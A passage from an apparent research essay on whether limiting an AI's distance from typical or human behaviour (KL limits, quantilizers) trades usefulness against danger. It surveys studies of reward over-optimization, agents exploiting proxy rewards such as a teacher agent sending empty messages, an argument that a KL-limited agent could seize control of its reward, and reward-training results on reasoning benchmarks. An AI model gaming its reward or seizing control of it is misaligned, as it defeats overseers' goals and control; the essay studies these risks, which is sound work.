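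One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the output about 6 nats from the starting model. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

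If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy model. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing samples of up to 1,000 answers, and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

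Under these formulas, R for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R peaks when ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
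| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

Premise 5 of the objection holds that usefulness and danger fall at about the same rate as the limit tightens. In these experiments that is false beyond the peak, where a tighter limit raises the gold score. Below the peak, a tighter limit lowers usefulness, but it lowers the damage faster. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score is a gain of αd minus a loss of βd², where d is the distance. Halving d from its value at the peak cuts the loss by three quarters but the gold score by only one quarter. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the language model's answers move away from those on which the proxy was reliable.

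This counts against premise 5, but an average score can hide rare disasters, as can a count of comparisons won. The gold model's scores may also differ from what people want, and the experiment could not detect that. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for systems that can.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization, and reached a higher peak. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A limit of 10 nats may therefore be strict for one method and loose for another. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early,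 although they suspected this result depended on their training settings.

Fresh labels might help more. Suppose training proceeds in k equal stages, and between stages people judge the model's new answers and developers retrain the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes R = d(α − β ln(d/k)), so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some value of k. The method also requires people who can judge the new answers, and Yudkowsky doubts that they could do so for a pivotal act.

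### Newer models and more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. To find how the best attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy, they varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

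The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A formula using ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth was slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. If gains are proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

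Aouad and colleagues also proved that if the true scores of answers follow a bell curve, a system within K nats of its starting point can improve its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This limit is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. Their theory recommends letting K grow with ln M, so more comparisons justify a looser limit on K. A smaller K than recommended leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

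For premise 5, this means the best distance from past behaviour depends partly on the quality of the proxy. A developer with few comparisons gives up little by staying close, because going further would mostly follow the proxy's errors. The bound on gains assumes a bell curve, so it is less informative about scientific discoveries. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, and they left tests with human preferences and with actual reinforcement learning to future work.

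*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against distance for several sizes of language model and reward model, but does not fit a law to them. Some of its exported distances are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, so even experimenters with full access to their models can have trouble recording how far the models have moved.

### Quantilizers against imitators and maximizers

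Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In each task the proxy score differed from the true score, and people had recorded themselves playing.

| Task | Proxy score | True score | Recordings | What a maximizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | How quickly it finishes | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | How long it keeps going and how far it travels | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
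| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball |

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the fraction q of recordings with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy. The methods section says q ranged from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results include values of q as low as 0.01.

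The maximizers all got high proxy scores and low true scores, and the quantilizers beat them in every task. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore true for the maximizers but mostly false for the imitators.

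Hopper illustrates extremal Goodhart. Among the human recordings, runs that leaned further forward tended to perform better, so the top 1% by lean were mostly good runs. A maximizer pushed the lean past anything in the recordings, and the robot fell. Loosening the limit from pure imitation to q = 0.01 raised the true score, and removing the limit lowered it. In the other two tasks, imitation did best, so a tighter limit reduced the exploit without reducing usefulness. Usefulness and exploits did not fall together all the way from maximizing to imitation in any of the three tasks.

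Of the three tasks, Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, yet Carey found no clear trend with q there. One reason may be that the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little training data for a network. The guarantee also holds for an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one.

People can already do all three tasks. The experiments could show whether a limit prevents an agent from playing pinball badly, but not whether it would also exclude a valuable result that people have not yet achieved, such as a cure for cancer.

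### What an imitator cannot rule out

A developer who wants a system to stay close to human behaviour usually has to keep it close to a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a system can stay close to such a model and still behave very differently from people.

Suppose careful operators never press a certain button. A model trained on their behaviour might still assign a probability of 1 in 22,000 to pressing it in an unfamiliar situation, because nothing in the data rules it out. An agent that always presses the button in that situation is only 10 nats from the model, but infinitely far from the operators.

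Pressing the button only occasionally requires even less KL divergence, because KL divergence is an average. An agent can raise the chance of a press to 10% with a divergence of less than 0.7 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could only about double the original chance of 1 in 22,000, because it limits how much more likely each action can become.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more data barely helps with this problem for an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that might describe its demonstrators. Each extra bit of length halves the initial weight the imitator gives a program.

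A program that predicts the demonstrators well can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to a high-scoring plan if some event ever happens. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favour the original. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the altered program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. When the event occurs, an agent can carry out the plan for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

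Informally, the theorem states that whenever a simple event happens for the first time, some plan scores nearly the maximum with only a modest total KL divergence from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on the complexity of the event, the scoring rule and a number used in searching for the plan, but not on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

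A nearly maximal score is a problem only if the agent gets it through exploits. The researchers think this is plausible for an agent clever enough to seize control of its own reward. In that case, the theorem strengthens premise 4. Reliably producing a cure with a base rate of one in a million takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. If seizing control takes only 10 nats, any KL limit loose enough to allow the cure also allows the agent to seize control.

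### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate model rated the tone of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

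The researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

The agents learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages too, and the rating model scored these as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agents used much of their allowed divergence from Mixtral early in the conversation to establish this pattern. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because Mixtral gives a high probability to continuing a pattern. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so increased their reward. The 10-nat agents could establish the pattern of silence within their limit only some of the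 time.

Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents' behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's.

The language model GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher.

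| Comparison | Preferred teacher | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral | 84.7% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral | 88.7% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat | 82.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty messages were about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token. Twenty nats over 256 tokens sounds negligible when expressed as less than 0.1 nats per token.

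Tightening the limit made these teachers better, so usefulness rose as exploitation fell. But the reward was such a poor guide to teaching that there was little usefulness to lose. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much room a seemingly tight limit leaves than of how much usefulness it sacrifices. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment confirms only part of their argument. It showed an optimizer amplifying a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out, but it did not show that the highest-scoring plans are generally simple. They wrote in 2024 that current systems were too weak to exhibit the full failure.

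### Asking for help when unsure

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, a person would continue with probability 90% and stop with probability 10%. Under the other, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The imitator continues with probability 60%, stops with probability 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

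If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrators, and it cannot take an action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to ask instead of act. It will ask most in unfamiliar situations, where the hypotheses disagree and where people would most want a superhuman system. An earlier theorem guarantees that requests become rare, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but the agent could still make many requests. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking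 completely.

Even if the imitator worked perfectly, the KL limit would still keep the agent fairly close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". That level of performance would probably satisfy someone who wants better medicine, but perhaps not Yudkowsky.

Nobody has measured how much usefulness is lost, because the exact method needs an impossible amount of computation. A group of different models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers every relevant possibility.

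### Designing things unlike the known ones

Design research is closer to the cancer example because it rewards results that do not yet exist. *CAD-Prompted Generative Models* (2024) reports on an image generator that drew bicycles, with an adjustable weight controlling how closely its pictures followed an image from computer-aided design software. Following the image made the bicycles look more feasible. At a weight of 0.35 it had no significant effect on how novel they seemed, but at 0.51 and above the novelty ratings fell significantly.

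So a mild limit could leave novelty unchanged while a stricter one reduced it, which does not fit the steady trade-off in premise 5. But the ratings were of pictures of bicycles that nobody rode, and a more novel bicycle isn't necessarily a better one.

Protein designers can test their results in a laboratory. They train a model to predict a property, such as brightness, from a protein's sequence of amino acids, and then search for sequences with better predicted values. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain in *Is novelty predictable?* that designers who want a protein with better properties than any known one must search away from the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Designers who trust the model too far get what the paper calls "rubbish", but they find nothing new if they refuse to extrapolate.

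How hard this is depends on what has to be new. A designer may want a new sequence for an enzyme that does a familiar job, for instance to avoid a patent. Such a protein is novel but can be typical in every property that matters. Several research groups have designed working proteins of this kind within known families. A protein that melts one degree higher has slightly new properties. One that catalyses a completely different reaction from any known protein has what Fannjiang and Listgarten call "radical novelty". They suggest that machine learning may already be close to reliable for less radical goals, but find radical novelty "much more elusive".

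The trade-off between ambition and reliability also varies from task to task. In one computational study, a setting controls how strongly the search favours fluorescent proteins with high predicted brightness. Turning it up raised both the predicted brightness and the uncertainty of the predictions, but for the same increase in uncertainty, predicted brightness rose much more for blue fluorescence than for red. Noisier measurements of red fluorescence may explain the difference. If so, better data would let designers seek brighter proteins at the same risk.

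Knowledge from outside the training data can also help. A model based on the physics of molecules should be about equally accurate everywhere, whereas a learned model is most accurate near its training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a method that combines the two according to how uncertain the learned model is. A designer could then consider proteins less like the known ones without relying entirely on extrapolation.

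These results support the first half of the objection better than the second. Radically new properties seem to require going outside the past data, and predictions become less trustworthy there. But the fluorescence study measured predicted brightness and uncertainty, not how often proteins worked in the laboratory, so it cannot establish that successes and failures change at the same rate.

Protein designers can also take risks. A common search method scores candidates higher when their properties are uncertain, because testing them improves the model. If a protein turns out to be dim, the laboratory has lost only the cost of one test, and it still has the measurement. An AI that chose among plans for the whole world in this way would favour the plans whose effects it could least predict, and if the result were bad enough, nobody would survive to update the model.

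## Whether reward training takes language models beyond what they could already produce

Protein designers who want radically new properties have to go beyond their data, but language models may be able to improve a great deal without doing so. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further by rewarding correct answers. Its scores in mathematics and programming often rise sharply. If the trained model mostly gives answers that the base model would have given occasionally, then large gains are possible within a reference distribution, in this case the distribution of the base model's outputs.

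The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution or, for code, runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, the model answers each question several times. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Automatic checks like these leave fewer exploits than a reward model does, so these experiments are more informative about usefulness than about danger.

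### Why the number of attempts matters

**Pass@k** is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts and is almost certain to solve it within 1,000.

Saying that a base model can produce an answer is informative only if we specify how many attempts it gets. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it also gives every text a nonzero probability, including a description of a cure for cancer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens at random would produce correct reasoning given an astronomically large number of attempts.

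Failures are also hard to interpret. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that if a model fails a question 8,192 times, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700. Finding an answer that appears once in 8,192 attempts takes 13 bits of selection, and finding a one-in-a-million cure would take 20. Most of these experiments therefore concern answers far more common than such a cure.

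### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reward-trained versions. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

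The results were similar in programming and in mathematics with pictures. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but no longer solved some that it had solved only rarely.

This experiment had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a small one to keep the model closer to its starting point, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, because staying closer to the base model should help a model keep more of its range. Although this is only one comparison, it suggests that a KL limit may not preserve what a base model can do.

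They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. For two AIME problems, these answers were about as probable per token as the base model's own more probable answers. If this holds more widely, training moves a model toward more probable answers, like the run of 1,000 heads, and a rule against improbable answers would do little to restrain it.

Imitating a stronger model did extend what a base model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In effect, imitation gave it a better reference distribution, but that distribution came partly from reward training, which had been used to train DeepSeek-R1.

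### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, which makes their pass@k misleadingly high.

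A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. Researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a reward-trained version of it, with another language model judging each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data.

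The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reason correctly within a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because Minerva contains many physics problems, while the training covered only mathematics.

They also proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning if it is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to a correct answer. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. On average, correct reasoning scores (1 − p)(α − β) above this, and faulty reasoning scores p(α − β) below it. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, correct reasoning scores 0.64 above the average and faulty reasoning 0.16 below, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

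But if p is zero, training has no correct reasoning to make more common. The proof therefore explains how a base model's occasional good reasoning becomes reliable, but not how a model could learn to reason in a way its base model never did.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They read each model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it can't explain why they also caught up in programming, where guesswork almost never produces code that passes every test.

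### Longer training and the questions it loses

Liu, Diao and colleagues claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin.

The ProRL model has 1.5 billion parameters and started from a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its developers penalized KL divergence from a reference model but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model they were training. The limit on divergence therefore moved with the model, much like the growing reference distribution that Marks proposed.

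Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested two versions of it and four larger models. They compared each with its starting model on questions in mathematics, science, logic, programming and general knowledge, allowing between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
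| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, and newly solved questions were at most 2% of any model's successes. Some of the changes are probably luck, because a model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question will solve it at least once in only 63% of sets of 8,192 attempts. But luck should produce gains as well as losses, so it is unlikely to explain why the second version of ProRL lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained.

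The same training made the models much more reliable. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On a hard version, ProRL succeeded on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question.

A model's success rate on a question can rise from 12% to 96% without the model moving far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues prove that the smallest change in KL divergence that achieves a given success rate multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Here the factor is 8 and the KL divergence is about 1.9 nats, less than half that of a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%. A fairly tight limit on KL divergence could therefore allow the whole improvement, but it would not let a model reliably produce a cure that it initially had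 a one-in-a-million chance of producing.

This ideal change makes every correct answer more likely, so it would never leave a model unable to solve a question it could solve before. The losses must therefore come from how the training works in practice. In a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, while its starting model solved 4%. After 1,024 attempts at each question, the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

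On three puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested:

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a row of digits according to a hidden rule | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Planning how to move boxes to their targets | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

The starting model might still catch up on the colouring task, since its score rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096. On the box task, doubling the attempts from 8,192 to 16,384 added only about one percentage point, so ProRL looks more likely to keep its lead there. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could often do the separate parts of such tasks but rarely all of them in one answer. Training may also have taught ProRL to write answers in the required format, although Wu and colleagues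 had already adjusted the checker to accept common variations.

They also compared reward training with imitation of written solutions, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same problem set. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the reward-trained model solved fewer than the starting model on four. On Minerva, the reward-trained model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the imitation-trained model. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved 67% and the reward-trained model 55%. Better examples may therefore do more than stronger selection to widen what a model can produce.

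### Newer studies

Two papers help explain why reward-trained models lose the ability to solve some problems and seldom learn to solve new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts per round, it will find a correct answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 rounds on average. It may need outside help, such as a carefully chosen sequence of easier problems, before rewards are of any use.

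Reward training also seems to teach models few new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models trained with rewards recalled facts much better than models without that training when given few attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

The clearest case of expansion comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then had it reduce long strings to one letter and rewarded it for ending on the right letter. Reducing the harder strings one step at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" without writing "bc" in between. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts,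 while the reward-trained model reliably found solutions within 16.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also counted exploits, meaning invalid rewrites in attempts that still ended on the right letter. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts kept many of these exploits, because it copied whatever those attempts contained. Reward training also used the failed attempts, and it made rewrites less likely if they were more common in failures than in successes. Invalid rewrites therefore stayed rare while valid shortcuts spread, so usefulness rose without a matching rise in exploits, contrary to premise 5. But this worked because invalid rewrites usually led to failure. An exploit that reliably earned the reward would have spread along with the valid shortcuts.

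The shortcuts were novel and very improbable under the base model, yet each was equivalent to a combination of familiar steps. They would fail a test based on how often the base model produces them, even though they follow the known rules. The base model might also have solved more of the strings with room to write out every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

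Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search for information with tools. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. If each of these six differences were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could do. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the agent towards the more successful strategies that the starting model already used.

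*KARL* (2026) reports that a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, did better in two attempts after training than in 16 before it. That is a big improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not have caught up. On the hard colouring task, ProRL's starting model had solved only 58% of the questions after 16 attempts but eventually solved them all. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that training expanded the range of problems a model could solve, when rewards began at an early stage of pre-training, but it tested this with only 32 attempts.

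Longer training may depend on preserving unlikely words. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reward training gradually suppresses improbable uses of words like "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. By protecting such words, they kept the training of a 32-billion-parameter model stable for 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours. On a 14-billion-parameter model, their method raised average accuracy in mathematics 2.66 percentage points above earlier methods. However, this gain could come entirely from solving more reliably the problems that the base model could already solve.

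### From benchmark answers to discoveries

A base model's distribution differs from the record of what people have done and accepted. The example of the teachers that learned to stay silent suggests that a behaviour can be much more probable under the model than among people. The model may also give a low probability to things people do every day but rarely write about. It also assigns probabilities to text, while a typicality limit is meant to restrict what happens when someone acts on that text.

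People also already knew the answers to the benchmark questions, so these tests don't show whether a few thousand attempts would produce a cure that nobody has found. Questions that were open at the time, some of which AI systems have since solved, would make a better test. Measuring pass@k also requires a way to recognize the right answer. A program can check 2,048 colourings of a network in moments, but checking 2,048 proposed cancer treatments could take decades of trials.

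The models in Wu and colleagues' six comparisons are far smaller than frontier models, and it is hard to predict how the results would change with size. A stronger base model can already solve more problems, which leaves fewer for reward training to add. But it also produces more correct attempts at hard problems, which gives the training more to reinforce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that base models with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after reward training, which is compatible with either effect. A stronger base model may also produce exploits more often, which a count of correct answers would not reveal.

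## How unusual discoveries were when they were made

Premise 3 of the objection is that valuable new results are atypical. The history of discovery is a better test of this than benchmarks are. A discovery can be unusual in its result, in its method, or only in a few steps, and a typicality limit would affect these cases very differently.

### Highly cited papers and their references

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. They could not compare the ideas in so many papers, so they compared the reference lists. Any two journals that a paper cites form a pair, which means that a paper citing 30 journals has 435 pairs. The researchers counted how often each pair really occurred, and how often it occurred after they had shuffled the citations at random. The score of a pair is

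z = (actual count − count expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance count.

A score above zero means that scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance predicts. The median of a paper's scores shows how conventional most of its references are, and the 10th percentile shows whether it also has some unusual pairs.

Most science is very conventional by this measure. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, a later chapter on the same data, reports that fewer than 4% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median score below zero, and more than half had a median above 64. About 41% had a 10th-percentile score below zero, so at least a tenth of their pairs were rarer than expected by chance.

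Papers were most likely to be highly cited when their references were very conventional overall but included some unusual combinations. About 9% of these papers were among the 5% most cited, compared with between 5% and 6% of papers with only one of these features and about 2% of papers with neither. Uzzi and colleagues also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

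A limit based only on a paper's median pair would allow nearly all science, including the most successful kind. Rejecting every paper with an unusual tail would exclude 41% of papers, including that same kind. But unusual pairs are far from enough for success, since about nine in ten papers of even the most successful kind did not become highly cited.

The measure tracks novelty less closely than it seems to. Suppose two large journals would appear together 1,000 times by chance, give or take 30, but they appear together only 800 times. The pair scores about −7 and counts as unusual, though hundreds of authors have used it. If two tiny journals would appear together 0.1 times by chance and one author cites them together for the first time, the pair scores about +3 and counts as conventional.

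Boyack and Klavans (2014) repeated the analysis on another database and argued that differences between disciplines confound the result. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked instead for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Papers with the most novel pairs were more likely to reach the top 1% by citations, but they took longer to do so, and their citation counts varied more. Studies that count citations over only a few years will therefore undervalue some of the most novel work.

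Citations are also only a rough measure of value. For decades the most cited paper has been one from 1951 describing a method for measuring the protein in a solution, which is useful but not the greatest discovery of the century. A fraudulent paper can also have a conventional reference list, so knowing how typical a paper's references are may help us find good papers but is almost no help in identifying exploits.

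### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, which means placing a stone diagonally next to an opponent's. Shoulder hits are common, but professionals rarely played them on the fifth line from the edge, as AlphaGo did. Several commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict strong human players' moves, which gave this one a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

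The move was less strange than that figure suggests. A Go position offers up to 361 moves, and most of them are improbable. If 100 moves in a typical position each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human player would choose one of them 1% of the time, or about once in a game of 100 moves per side. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo's network had assigned a similar probability.

It is also unclear how much AlphaGo needed such moves. A rule against any move that a human had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing would have blocked move 37, but nobody knows whether AlphaGo would have lost the game without it. None of its three other wins is famous for a comparable move.

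Very strong play seems to be atypical mainly because it is so consistently good, rather than because it includes surprising moves. An agent that played exactly like a person except that it was certain to play move 37 would be ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from human play. Suppose another agent plays 100 moves in a game and always chooses a good move that people would choose half the time. Each choice adds 0.69 nats, so the whole game adds 69. The second agent is more than seven times as far from human play as the first, even though none of its individual moves would surprise anybody. A limit of 10 nats per game would allow one move 37 but not 100 of these ordinary good moves in a row.

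AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky cites in his first point in *AGI Ruin*, is a later DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go this way and beaten the version of AlphaGo that played Lee by 100 games to none. These results don't establish that play better than people's must also be unlike theirs.

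The evidence from board games is mixed. AlphaGo Zero worked out many of the corner sequences that professionals had used for generations, and AlphaZero came to play the chess openings most popular with people. But AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some corner sequences that nobody had known. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it. So the best play overlapped heavily with human play but differed often enough to affect results.

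Professional Go players changed how they played after superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players began making better decisions, and novel ones more often. Some of this better play would be atypical compared with games from before 2016, but not compared with games from after 2016.

### Erdős problems

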